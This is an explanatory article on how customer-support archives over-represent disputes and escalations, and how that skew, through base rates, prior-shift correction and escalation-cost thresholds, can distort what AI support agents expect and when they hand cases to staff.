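# How support archives full of exceptions affect what AI support agents expect

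## What support archives contain and how AI agents use them

An AI support agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that talks with a company's customers and tries to settle their requests. Companies often build these agents from their support archive, which contains stored tickets (the records a support system opens for each request), chats and call transcripts. An archive can hold a much larger share of disputes and breakdowns than the agent will meet.

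Suppose an online shop has built a support agent from several years of past chats. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent can answer from the tracking data, ask for an order number, or hand the conversation to a person. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a deployed customer-service agent with the same choices, which they call answer, clarify and human handoff. For most parcels, the agent should simply read the tracking status and pass it on. The sample instructions for a parcel-tracking bot in *OffTopicEval* (2025) treat status updates as the bot's main job and send customers with lost or damaged parcels to the carrier. But if the shop's past chats about parcels came mostly from people whose parcels never arrived, the agent's builders have given it many examples in which this question opens a dispute. Whether that changes what the agent does with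 the next customer is an empirical question, and it depends first on which cases get into the archive.

### From a customer's need to a stored record

Customers who wonder about a parcel often check the tracking page first. If the page answers their question, the shop may log the visit, but nobody opens a ticket. Tickets come from people who skipped the self-service pages or didn't find an answer there. *Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) found that most questions reaching the help desk at Purdue University's research computing centre had already been answered in the user guides or in someone else's earlier ticket. Users filed new tickets because the guides are hard to navigate and they cannot search the old tickets.

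Customers usually reach a chatbot next, and the software's settings determine which chats are kept. Until October 2025, Zendesk, a large vendor of ticketing software, did not create tickets for chats that its AI agent handled alone, and kept them only as transcripts for 30 days (Zendesk, 2025). The ticket archive therefore included parcel questions that the bot passed to staff but not those it answered itself. Ticketing of bot-only chats became the default in February 2026, and Zendesk (2026) made it compulsory from 4 May, except for some customers on its advanced product.

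That has narrowed the gap without closing it. According to Zendesk's *Understanding AI agent tickets for AI agent only conversations*, the system still leaves bot-only tickets out of ticket exports, most reports and the lists that its API returns by default, and it does not create tickets for older chats. A developer who exports "all tickets" may therefore receive only the tickets that people handled. In contrast, every phone call that the AI agent takes becomes a regular ticket when the agent has finished, so a company's chat and phone archives can differ for this reason alone.

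The record becomes much fuller once a person takes over. A Purdue ticket holds the whole thread, including the problem, clarifying questions, staff replies, signatures and quoted e-mail. Cases that front-line staff cannot finish go to specialists, whose notes vary considerably. *RAFT* (2026), a system that searches closed IT cases for help with open ones, had to handle closed tickets that contained no useful diagnosis or remedy. Staff never write down some of what they know.

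Handoffs can also help train the next version of the agent. In the system Wu and colleagues describe, unresolved conversations go to human support staff, who see the agent's attempted reply beside the help articles it could have used and mark the right article. Those marks become training data, but few of them reflect the agent's easy successes because they come from conversations it failed to settle.

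### Routine cases, exceptions and base rates

An exception is a case that involves a dispute, a failure, an escalation or a departure from the normal procedure. A routine case is a request settled without any of these. Escalation means passing a case from an AI agent to a person, or from front-line staff to someone with more authority.

Some real conversations are hard to classify as either routine or a dispute. *The JDDC Corpus* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents about a million after-sales chats from the Chinese retailer JD.com. In the paper's example, a customer asks to change a delivery address to another city, learns that this is impossible, asks how long a refund would take, complains about the inconvenience and then lets the matter go. The staff member follows the procedure throughout. An annotator would call this chat routine if judging by the opening request, but a dispute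 if judging by tone.

Escalation is also a poor sign of conflict. FitSM, a standard for IT service management whose definition EGI reproduces, distinguishes hierarchical escalation, to a person with more authority, from functional escalation, to a person with other skills or privileges. Many Purdue tickets record staff raising a storage quota or adding a user to a queue. Those users needed staff because they lacked the privileges to make the change themselves, not because they had a quarrel with anyone. An AI agent that can't issue refunds will likewise hand over many friendly customers, and if all handoffs are filed together, the archive will mix them with the angry ones.

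A base rate is the share of cases in a population that are of a given kind, and the population must be stated. In an invented example, a shop serves 10,000 customers in a month, and 100 of them end up in a dispute. Two thousand customers look for help, and half find what they need on the tracking page. The other 1,000, including all 100 with a dispute, open a chat, and each chat gets a ticket. The bot settles 700 chats, including 10 disputes, and passes the other 300, including 90 disputes, to staff.

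| Population | Cases | Disputes | Base rate of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| All contacts, self-service included | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| All tickets, bot-only chats included | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Human-handled tickets | 300 | 90 | 30% |

All four percentages are correct, but which one matters depends on which chats the agent will handle. If it answers every chat first, 10% of its chats will be disputes, so an archive of human-handled tickets overstates their frequency threefold. If it takes over the staff's queue, behind the existing bot, 30% will be disputes, and the same archive has the right mix.

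Human staff also handle many routine questions, so their archives are not always full of trouble. In the JD.com chats, all of which involved human staff, the five most common purposes were warranty and return policy, delivery time, changing an order, checking an order's status and contacting customer service. These categories don't show how the chats ended, though, and a chat with an ordinary purpose can still go badly, as the address-change chat did.

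Complaints probably make up a larger share of an archive's words than of its cases. *One System to Rule them All* (2021), which gathered a month of requests to 28 chatbots of Colombian companies, reports that dissatisfied customers almost always use more words. How this affects a model depends on how it is trained. Barezi and colleagues trained their model to predict only the reply, so a long complaint carried no extra weight unless it also drew a long answer.

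### How the archive reaches the agent

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to use an archive. Developers continue training an existing language model on the company's records, which changes the model's internal weights. The Purdue team started with 15,268 tickets and used a language model to extract questions and resolutions from each thread. They dropped 1,153 tickets as unresolved and 783 more because the extraction failed. Many of the remaining replies described a staff member's action or a brief outage, and a model trained on them would claim to have granted access that it cannot grant. The team had a model rewrite such replies as instructions for requesting the change, then deleted 632 question-and-resolution pairs that still claimed an action or reported a temporary condition. After further cleaning, they trained on 11,244 pairs. They advise treating tickets "as data, not as answers".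 Such cleaning also changes the proportion of exceptions in the data, because an unresolved ticket is a failure and therefore an exception, and the team dropped every ticket that the model recognised as unresolved.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a request comes in, the system searches the archive for similar cases and adds them to the model's input. The Purdue team tried this with the same training pairs, fetching the five closest for each question. The fine-tuned model's answers agreed better with what staff had written, but ratings from one of the two language models that judged correctness showed no clear difference. The search rule determines which cases the agent receives. In *ASTRA* (2026), which diagnoses faults in Nokia mobile networks, a language model picks the old tickets that would help an engineer most, such as those with a comparable failure in the same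 component. Other systems condense the archive beforehand. *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) extracts question-and-answer pairs from past conversations and stores them as a knowledge base. An entry on the refund period does not show how many customers asked about it.

Developers can also paste a few past cases into the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request. Anthropic's *Ticket routing* guide says that its Claude model can sort tickets well with a few dozen labelled examples. With so few examples, whoever picks them also decides what share are routine cases and what share are exceptions.

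Agents can also use archives less directly, through rules extracted from transcripts. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked from about 350,000 transcripts held by Dialpad, a company that sells business phone and contact-centre software. They had a language model list the steps that staff took in each call, grouped similar sequences into 858 clusters, and wrote a procedure for each cluster from at most ten of its transcripts. Because of this cap, a workflow that staff followed in thousands of calls supplied no more transcripts than one they followed in ten. Automatic filtering and expert review left 80 procedures.

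Extraction is also hard. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave AI developers typical business records, including transcripts, e-mail threads, helpdesk exports and call recordings. Some tasks also included a simulated client who knew rules that were missing from the records. The best AI developer built agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts. One cause was that the AI developers searched the records by keyword instead of reading them, so they found particular cases but got no overview. Some companies avoid the problem by not building routines from past chats. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes agents whose routines come from the written procedures for human staff instead.

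Finally, archives supply test sets, and a skewed test can mislead builders even when the agent is sound. Gung, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Intent Induction from Conversations for Task-Oriented Dialogue Track at DSTC 11*, note that a few purposes account for most real service calls, with a long tail of rare ones. Their conversations imitate that skew, but they balanced the test sets across purposes. Chen and colleagues filled one of their three challenge sets mainly with rare and hard questions. The Purdue team removed test questions that closely resembled a training question, to keep answers from leaking into the test. This sensible precaution also reduces the share of questions that people ask repeatedly. High scores on tests like these show that an agent can handle variety, but they are a poor guide to how well it will handle everyday requests.

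### Why companies collect exceptions on purpose

If one contact in a thousand involves a particular kind of dispute, a random sample of 2,000 contacts will contain about two examples, which is too few for an agent to learn from or be tested on. The agent also learns almost nothing from the thousandth question about a delivery date. Builders therefore have good reason to search for rare cases, where an agent most needs examples.

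In *From Transcripts to AI Agents*, Pachtrachai, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a procedure for selecting transcripts. They built assistants for real estate and specialist recruitment from recorded calls, first discarding transcripts that scored below 0.8 for the quality of the staff's side of the conversation. From the rest, they repeatedly added whichever transcript covered the most topics not yet in the collection. Once the collection includes a transcript about delivery dates, the method skips others that cover only that topic. The quality filter may have the opposite effect, since calls that broke down probably score worse.

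A collection like this can teach an agent how to handle a dispute, but not how often disputes occur. Fifty refund disputes and fifty parcel questions make a reasonable set of examples. Problems arise only if the agent, or the person tuning it, expects half of each day's requests to be refund disputes.

### Three suspected errors

Over-escalation means escalating cases that would have cost less, counting errors and labour, if the agent had handled them. For example, a customer whose parcel is already on the van has to wait in a queue for a person. A high number of handoffs does not prove over-escalation, because the company may require them. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) gives the example of a business rule that sends any question about a specific order to a human. Prompts also have large effects. Pachtrachai and colleagues replaced a prompt that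 favoured early escalation with their final design, which also moved the agent's knowledge out of the prompt. The share of simulated calls that the assistant completed alone rose from 3% to 25% in recruitment but fell from 52% to 35% in real estate. Isolating the archive's effect would require training the same language-model agent on a skewed archive and on a corrected one, with nothing else changed, and no such experiment appears to exist.

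The number of chats an agent hands off is an unreliable measure of whether it expects conflict. An agent that expects conflict might answer a question about a parcel itself but still apologise for a loss that has not happened, demand proof of purchase, or mistake a curt message for an angry one. An agent that knows how rare disputes are may still escalate half its chats because its instructions tell it to take no risks.

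An agent can misjudge what customers usually want even when nobody is hostile. For example, a customer may ask when a parcel will arrive, and the agent starts a refund because similar conversations in its examples ended in refunds. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare what the agent assumed each customer needed with what the customer actually needed, across a sample of real requests to the agent.

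## Surveys and counts of how far exceptions are over-represented

Cases drop out at several points between a customer's need and a training set. Some customers never have a problem, and some have one but keep quiet. Others find the answer themselves or get help that staff barely record, and dataset builders then choose from what remains. No public study appears to follow one company's customers through all of these points. The best figures come from different companies and years, so nobody can multiply them into one estimate, but they suggest which points change the mix of cases most.

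### Who has a problem

The National Customer Rage Survey has tracked Americans' problems as customers since 2003 and repeats questions from a 1976 White House study. *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (Broetzmann and Beinhacker, 2025) reports that 77% of respondents had experienced a problem with a product or service in the past year. Of those, 64% felt rage and half raised their voice. In 1976, 32% had reported a problem. The 2025 sample was 1,000 US respondents, who answered online (AZ Big Media, 2025).

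Each respondent looks back over a whole year, and the questions about rage concern that person's most serious problem, so these figures don't measure the share of customers who are angry at any given moment. Suppose someone makes 200 purchases a year, each with the same small, independent chance *p* of going wrong. The chance of at least one problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^200, which reaches 77% when *p* is about 0.7%. So 77% of customers could have a problem in a year when more than 99% of purchases go well. The 200 is invented and real problems tend to cluster, but for anyone who buys often, the yearly figure will be far higher than the rate per purchase.

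The survey can't show what share of a support desk's contacts involve problems either, because it counts problems rather than contacts. A customer who asked about delivery dates three times and got prompt answers would have had no problem to report. No survey of similar standing appears to count both routine contacts and complaints.

### Who contacts the company

Broetzmann and Beinhacker do not report what share of people with a problem complained about it. The latest public figure seems to come from Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *Key Findings & Implications from the 2020 National Customer Rage Study* (2020), which draws on 1,026 households. Of the households with a problem, 72% complained to the company about their most serious one of the year. People probably complain less often about small annoyances. Unreported problems never enter the archive, which works against the suspected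 skew toward exceptions. The size of this effect is unknown because there is no matching figure for the share of people with a routine question who contact support.

Repeat contacts have the opposite effect. Complainants in the 2020 study contacted the company 2.9 times on average. Some 28% did so once, 29% twice, 33% three to five times, and 10% six times or more. This implies that the 43% who made three or more contacts produced about 70% of all contacts. If a company opens a new ticket for each contact, these cases will make up most of its complaint records. Complaints about mobile phones took 3.7 contacts on average, compared with 2.3 for cable or satellite television. A company that adds repeat contacts to the existing ticket avoids this double counting, although the ticket gets longer.

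Customers also choose between channels, so an archive from one channel covers only some customers. AZ Big Media reports that in 2025, 45% of complainants mainly used digital channels such as e-mail, chat and social media, and 33% used the telephone.

Some requests now bypass companies. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that, when they had a service issue, they were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. A general AI model can explain how to reset a router but usually can't refund a payment, so this shift probably keeps more routine questions than disputes away from companies. Gartner's published figures do not break the shift down by type of request.

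### What self-service removes

Self-service can raise the share of disputes among the cases that reach staff if it settles routine cases more often than disputes. For example, a company might receive 1,000 contacts, of which 970 are routine and 30 are disputes. If its chatbot settles 70% of the routine cases and 10% of the disputes, staff receive 291 routine cases and 27 disputes. Disputes then make up 8.5% of the cases staff handle, compared with 3% of all contacts.

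The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the number of disputes divided by the number of routine cases:

odds after = odds before × (share of disputes that get through ÷ share of routine cases that get through)

In the example, 90% of disputes and 30% of routine cases get past the chatbot, so the odds that a case is a dispute triple. The same rule applies at every other point where cases drop out, and the effects of successive points multiply. A chatbot that settled 70% of both kinds would shrink the archive without changing its mix. The cases the chatbot does settle form an archive skewed the other way, with 679 routine cases and 3 disputes (0.4%).

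The 70% and 10% are invented, but there are real figures for chatbots. Gartner (2023) surveyed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023. Customers who had used a chatbot at some stage resolved 58% of returns and cancellations, but only 17% of billing disputes. They were almost equally likely to try a chatbot for either, so the difference comes from what the chatbots could do, not from customers taking their disputes elsewhere.

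These two figures give a more dramatic picture than the full list. CX Today's *Gartner* gives rates for thirteen kinds of issue from the same survey. Customers resolved 26% of status checks and 25% of complaints. The rate for questions about a product or service, which sound routine, was 19%, barely above the rate for billing disputes. The article gives 48% for returns and cancellations, while Gartner's own release gives 58%. Neither reports how many customers each rate is based on, so small differences between issues mean little.

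The table below applies these rates to the example, treating all routine cases as if they were of the one kind named.

| Source of the rates | Routine cases settled | Disputes settled | Odds of a dispute multiply by | Disputes among the cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 10% | 3.0 | 8.5% |
| Gartner: returns and billing disputes | 58% | 17% | 2.0 | 5.8% |
| CX Today: status checks and complaints | 26% | 25% | 1.0 | 3.0% |

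The figures in all three rows apply only if every customer tries the chatbot first. In Gartner's survey, only 8% of customers had used one in their most recent service experience. A chatbot that customers can easily avoid hardly changes the archive, however selective it is. If 8% of the 1,000 contacts went through a chatbot with the rates in the second row, the share of disputes among the remaining cases would rise from 3% to 3.1%.

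Other forms of self-service also seem to have filtered out few issues. BizTechReports' *Gartner Survey Finds Only 14% of Customer Service Issues Are Fully Resolved* reports a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers. Although 73% used self-service at some point, they fully resolved only 14% of issues there, and only 36% of those they called "very simple". Even if self-service removed 36% of the routine cases in the example and no disputes, disputes would make up only 4.6% of the remaining cases.

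All of these surveys are older than the current generation of AI agents, which can look up orders and change bookings. Better agents will probably settle more routine cases, and the skew in the cases left to people could then approach or pass that of the invented example. Customers' reluctance to retry chatbots may slow this down. In another survey, Gartner (2026) found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The rest will presumably take their next routine question to a person, which makes the staff's archive less skewed. Gartner also advises companies to start chatbots on the types of issue they have been shown to resolve reliably. Companies that follow this advice will mainly remove easy cases from the staff's archive, which makes it more skewed.

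### Which cases get a full written record

The clearest measurement of the whole sequence comes from IT service desk logs that Rabobank, a Dutch bank, released for the BPI Challenge (2014), a contest in analysing business processes. When bank employees phoned or e-mailed about an IT fault, a service desk agent opened a short "interaction" record. If the agent could solve the problem directly, the record ended there. Otherwise the agent opened an "incident" record, which passed the case to a group of specialists, and the system logged each step they took.

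Van den Spiegel, Dieltjens and colleagues (2014), in *BPI Challenge 2014*, counted 147,004 interactions, of which only 52,754 (36%) were linked to an incident. A sentence in their paper gives 36% as the unlinked share, but their table shows it is the linked share. The log of steps has 466,737 entries, about ten per incident, and does not cover calls that ended at the service desk.

Each of these handovers is a functional escalation, so escalations make up about 36% of Rabobank's call log and nearly all of its step-by-step log. A developer would naturally prefer to train an agent on the step-by-step log, since it shows what staff did and in what order, but that log contains almost no cases that the front line settled alone.

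Failed fixes show a similar pattern. Staff reopened an incident when they found soon after closing it that the solution had not worked. Of the 46,606 incidents, 2,284 (4.9%) have a reopening time. That is about 1.6 reopenings per hundred logged calls. The comparison is rough because the short records have no field for reopening. If a quick fix failed, the employee probably called again and the desk logged a new interaction.

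Rabobank's system also reduced one source of skew. Agents could link several calls about the same fault to one incident, and the 52,754 linked calls point to 46,088 different incidents. A large outage therefore carries more weight in a count of calls than in a count of incidents.

These figures describe employees with broken software, so they should not be applied to consumers asking a shop for refunds. The mechanism is more general, since many organisations write most about the cases that took longest. Still, longer records are not always more complete. Rabobank's staff left the handling time blank in 28% of incidents, and Van den Spiegel and colleagues warn that operators filled in many manual fields inconsistently. No study appears to have measured whether notes on easy fixes are less detailed than notes on hard ones when both use the same form.

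Requests that never reach a log are harder still to count, and no published count of them seems to exist. Rabobank's procedure required the desk to log calls and e-mails, but people in any office also ask passing technicians for help. These requests are probably quick and routine, so leaving them out would make problems look more common in an archive than they are in the work itself.

IT departments also distinguish incidents, in which something has broken, from service requests, in which someone wants information, access or new equipment. Rabobank's interaction records include a category that separates faults from requests for information. Van den Spiegel and colleagues concentrated on total volumes because they were studying how software changes affected the desk's workload. Anyone with the data could check whether requests for information are rarer among the incidents than among all the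 calls. This would directly test whether ordinary needs are under-represented in the fuller record, but published comparisons of this kind are hard to find.

### Which records end up in a dataset

Companies seldom release their private support conversations, so researchers often use public ones. *Customer Support on Twitter* contains about three million tweets and replies involving twenty large brands, including Amazon, Apple, Uber and Delta. Because Twitter is public, it could attract complaints from customers who got nowhere by phone and hope that an audience may help. In the 2025 Rage Survey, 24% of complainants had posted about their problem on social media, up from 14% in earlier waves.

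Nobody seems to have measured the share of complaints in the whole collection. *Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media* (Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras, 2019) gives the nearest figure, based on a separate set of tweets to 93 customer-service accounts, several of them belonging to the same brands. Two annotators read 1,971 tweets and classed 1,232 of them (62.4%) as complaints. The share ranged from 55% for clothing companies to 74% for a mixed group of other firms, with food and drink at 73%.

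These shares depend heavily on how the researchers defined a complaint and how they drew the sample. They counted a tweet as a complaint if it described something that fell short of what the writer had hoped for. One of their examples is a polite message about a necklace that has not arrived a week after the order, which a support agent might settle by looking up the parcel. The researchers also took the same number of tweets from each account, so quiet accounts counted as much as busy ones. They used only tweets that the company had answered, but in the 2025 Rage Survey, 43% of people who had posted a complaint got no reply.

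The 62% figure is a fair estimate for answered tweets under a broad definition, but it does not show that conflict is over-represented on Twitter. Showing that would require applying the same definition to a company's tweets and its private chats, and no such comparison appears to be public.

Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues then added 1,478 random tweets that were not addressed to the support accounts, so that complaints would not dominate their tests. If none of the added tweets was a complaint, complaints fell to 36% of the set. Neither figure is the base rate of any support desk, and a model trained on the enlarged set would learn a proportion that the researchers chose.

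Hardalov, Koychev and Nakov (2018) narrowed the Twitter collection further in *Towards Automated Customer Support*, training early chatbots on the tweets to Apple's support account. They removed every message that sent the customer to another channel, such as private messages, because such replies taught the model nothing useful. The remaining conversations average 2.6 turns, so most end after one answer from the company. This filter also removed many cases that needed account details or a longer investigation. Those cases could be disputes or ordinary account changes, so it is unclear whether removing them raises or lowers the share of exceptions.

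Singh, Shreya and colleagues (2025), in *Talk, Snap, Complain*, also started with Apple's conversations and annotated 2,004 of them for a system that classifies grievances. Their scheme counts every conversation as a complaint and has no label for a customer who only wants information. Annotators gave the mildest of the four severity labels, "no explicit reproach", to 235 conversations (12%) and the harshest, "accusation", to 484. This suits a study of how severe complaints are, but a developer who reused the dataset as a sample of support conversations would conclude that nobody contacts Apple just to ask a question.

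Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) used an even more elaborate selection from the same Twitter collection to build *ServiceBench*, a test of complaint handling described in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*. They began with about 160,000 conversations with airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. They kept only those that a sentiment model rated as clearly negative, then used a language model to remove conversations that expressed anger without naming a concrete failure. They turned the rest into 14,373 candidate cases and selected 2,500 of them.

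Ng and colleagues also balanced the selection across industries and 184 categories of complaint. Hotels supplied only 1.5% of the original conversations and airlines almost half, but the balancing evens this out. The benchmark therefore leaves out customers who were not complaining and also makes rare complaints as prominent as common ones. Both choices are reasonable, because Ng and colleagues set out to test how agents handle complaints. They also used such scenarios for training. They first fine-tuned a smaller model on 5,125 examples, all from conversations in which a language model played the customer and was told to open with disappointment or anger.

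Selection can also remove failures. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built only from tickets that staff at a real cloud-computing service had successfully resolved. Its 1,500 tasks come from the twenty categories with the most tickets, such as servers, registration and text messaging, so rare kinds of request dropped out too. When a language model labelled 3,307 staff replies by purpose, 63% offered a solution and only 2% tried to appease the customer. Developers who relied on this dataset would expect technically demanding but rather calm customers whose problems can always be solved.

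*NatCS* (Gung, Moeng and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of conversations written and acted out to resemble real phone calls. The paper compares them with calls from five commercial call centres, three in retail and two in finance. The imitation calls were much closer to the real ones than earlier datasets had been. They averaged 60 to 72 turns, against 53 to 100 in the five centres, and were also closer in turn length and in how hard the text was for a language model to predict.

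We can't tell from any of this whether *NatCS* has the right share of disputes. The comparisons cover length, vocabulary, the variety of requests, the function of each turn and, in one check, how common each purpose is. They do not count disputes, escalations or calls that ended badly. The human ratings could not have filled this gap, because the six researchers who judged how realistic the conversations seemed read only the first five turns after the customer stated a request and so rarely saw how a call ended.

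Gung and colleagues specified in advance that at least 5% of conversations should include frustration, and another 5% a request that staff could not fulfil because information was missing. They estimated these targets after reading ten calls from one call centre. The smallest share above zero that can be observed in ten calls is 10%, so the 5% must be partly a guess. Even if all ten callers had been calm, the true share of frustrated callers could have been as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

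The imitation calls in *NatCS* are about the right length on average, but they vary much less, with a standard deviation of 19 to 25 turns, compared with 29 to 70 in the real centres. Real archives evidently contain some very long calls that *NatCS* lacks. Some of these may be disputes, while others may come from customers who like to chat or who have five requests at once. Nobody can tell which are disputes without labels for how the calls ended.

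### Failures that leave no record

Exceptions may be scarce when a company records every contact. At IBM, for example, only about one support ticket in 250 led to an escalation. An agent trained on all such tickets in their natural proportions would see very few escalations, so its builders would have more reason to worry about missed escalations than about false alarms. Exceptions are over-represented in particular selections of records, such as human-handled tickets, detailed incident logs and complaint datasets.

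Even a complete archive understates failure if unhappy customers leave without complaining, as 28% of households with a problem did in 2020. The archive may also make the experience of those who do complain look better than it was. Broetzmann and Beinhacker report that 40% of complainants in 2025 were completely satisfied or delighted with how the company resolved the matter. That is the highest share the survey has recorded, but the other 60% were less than fully satisfied, and a support system may well list many of their tickets as solved.

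Chatbots make such cases easy to miss, because a customer who gives up and closes the window can look exactly like one who got an answer. In the worked example, the chatbot settled 679 routine cases. If 5% of those customers had actually given up, the archive would contain about 34 failures counted as routine, more than the 30 disputes among the original contacts.

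## How a skewed sample can produce wrong expectations

An archive with too many disputes misleads an agent only if the frequency of disputes in the records affects how the agent interprets a new message. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of this effect for a program that outputs well-calibrated probabilities. The rule also suggests what may go wrong with a language model that writes replies, but only experiments can show whether it does.

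### How a base rate enters a prediction

Suppose a classifier reads the message "Where is my parcel?" and estimates the chance that the case is a dispute. In odds, Bayes' rule is:

odds of a dispute given the message = prior odds × (frequency of such messages among disputes ÷ their frequency among routine cases)

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone reads the message, that the case is a dispute. The ratio in brackets measures how much the message changes those odds. If a dispute is three times as likely as a routine case to produce this message, reading it triples the odds, whatever they were before.

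A classifier that learns from the archive also learns the archive's prior odds. The chats it meets after deployment have different ones. As long as each kind of case still looks the same, the ratio in brackets has the same value in both places, so it cancels when we divide one equation by the other:

deployment odds = archive odds × (deployment prior odds ÷ archive prior odds)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same correction for any number of kinds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies it to medicine, where developers often train models on a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than a clinic sees.

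If 30% of the archive's cases are disputes but only 3% of the agent's chats will be, the prior odds of a dispute are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.429, in the archive and 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or 0.031, in deployment. To correct for the difference, the classifier's odds are multiplied by 0.031 ÷ 0.429, or 0.072. A message that the classifier scores as 50% likely to be a dispute has odds of 1, which the correction lowers to 0.072, a probability of about 6.7%.

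| Probability of a dispute, by the archive's mix | Probability where 3% of chats are disputes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 88% |

A dispute is the more likely explanation only when a message's archive score is above 93%. With three or more kinds of case, the developer multiplies each kind's probability by the ratio of its deployment share to its archive share, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

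The prior matters most when the message is ambiguous. Suppose the agent looks up the parcel and finds it on the delivery van, a status 100 times rarer among disputes than among routine cases. The chance of a dispute is then 0.4% with the archive's prior and 0.03% with the correct one, a difference too small to change any sensible decision. A wrong prior can distort the agent's estimate much more when all it has is a short opening message such as "I need help with my order".

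An archive can also make disputes look rarer than they are. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after an outage. By the formula, a message that would have had a 50% chance of being a complaint before the outage has an 86% chance after it.

The correction works only if the original scores are calibrated. If messages that score 90% are disputes 70% of the time, the corrected figure should be 14%, not 39%. Poor calibration may be the bigger problem in practice. Iqbal and colleagues tested several models by resampling labelled datasets to change the mix. On a hate-speech dataset, the stated confidence of Jev, a commercial decision model, was already off by 28 percentage points on average. Moderate changes in the mix mostly added less than 1.5 points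 to the models' errors, although larger changes added more.

### When an agent should escalate

A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes what the agent does. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, describe the choice with two costs. Escalating a case costs a person's labour. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right, but if it is wrong the company pays an error cost, which is larger than the labour cost. If *p* is the agent's chance of being right, acting costs (1 − *p*) × error cost on average. Escalating is cheaper when the labour cost is below that amount, which is the case when:

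*p* < 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost)

If a handoff takes €4 of staff time and a mistake costs €20, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 80%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove two theorems about this rule. According to the first, if the agent's estimates of *p* are perfectly calibrated, this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost. Below it, escalating is always cheaper, and above it, acting is always cheaper, so any other threshold sends the cases in between the wrong way. (This assumes that some cases do fall in between. If none do, moving the threshold changes nothing.)

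By the second theorem, if an agent uses the right escalation threshold but misjudges its accuracy by a constant amount, expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If the threshold is 80%, an agent that always rates itself 10 points too low escalates every case where its true accuracy is below 90%, and one that always rates itself 10 points too high escalates only those below 70%.

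The proof uses the fact that a misdirected case costs more the further it lies from the threshold. An underconfident agent that hands over a case it had an 85% chance of getting right spends €4 to avoid an expected loss of €3. At 89%, the expected loss avoided is only €2.20. If cases are spread evenly over all values of *p*, a bias of 10 points wastes an average of 10 cents per case, and one of 20 points wastes 40 cents. Small biases therefore waste little in this example, but the waste grows with the square of the bias.

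The bias from a skewed archive varies with the message's score. In the table above, the dispute estimate is 43 points too high for a message scored 50%, but only 11 points too high for one scored 99%. The second theorem is therefore only a rough guide to the harm skew causes, and applying the threshold directly is better.

An agent that must be at least 80% sure a case is not a dispute before treating it as routine should escalate when the chance of a dispute exceeds 20%. If it trusts its archive scores, it escalates every message that scores above 20%. But where only 3% of chats are disputes, an archive score of 78% corresponds to a true chance of 20%, so the agent over-escalates every message that scores between 20% and 78%.

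The same skew can also make an agent escalate too little. Suppose the agent scores a message as 90% likely to be a dispute and therefore opens a compensation claim. The true probability is 39%, well below the threshold, so it should have passed the case to a person. Bayes' rule shows that the estimate is wrong, but whether the agent escalates too often or too seldom depends on what it was about to do.

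Costly mistakes, like company rules, can justify a high escalation rate. If a mistake costs €200, for example because the agent can close accounts, the accuracy threshold for handling a case without staff rises to 98%. An agent with a 95% chance of being right on each case should then escalate all of them, because handling 1,000 cases itself would produce 50 mistakes costing €10,000, whereas staff could handle them for €4,000. To find over-escalation, a company needs to know how often the agent would have been right on the cases it handed over, and what its mistakes would have cost. Escalation also depends on the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that language models differ widely in how accurate they must be before they act.

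The rule doesn't account for mistakes by the person who takes over. If staff get 5% of these cases wrong, and those mistakes do as much harm as the agent's, the threshold drops by five percentage points. The rule also leaves out the option of asking a clarifying question, which may be better than either choice when the message is vague.

Developers don't need perfect probabilities. Flores and colleagues point out that a score can support the best decision if it is accurate at the threshold and on the correct side of the threshold everywhere else. The deployment base rate doesn't always have to be exact either. If between 2% and 5% of chats are disputes, a message with an archive score of 50% has a true chance of between 5% and 11% of being a dispute, and an agent with a 20% limit should handle it in either case.

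### When the archive also changes what each kind of case looks like

The odds formula assumes label shift, which means that the mix of case types changes but cases of each type look the same as before. Flores and colleagues consider this plausible when the label causes the evidence, as a disease causes its symptoms. Support cases can work the same way. A lost parcel causes a certain kind of message, and if the courier loses more parcels one week, more of these messages arrive but customers write them the same way.

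Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that under label shift, a fixed classifier's recall for each kind of case stays the same. Its precision changes, however. A classifier that catches 90% of disputes and wrongly flags 10% of routine cases has a precision of 79% in an archive with 30% disputes. Where only 3% of chats are disputes, its precision is 22%, because false alarms from routine cases far outnumber the disputes it catches. Companies can check whether recall has stayed the same by hand-labelling a sample of new chats. If it has changed by more than chance would explain, something other than the base rate must have changed.

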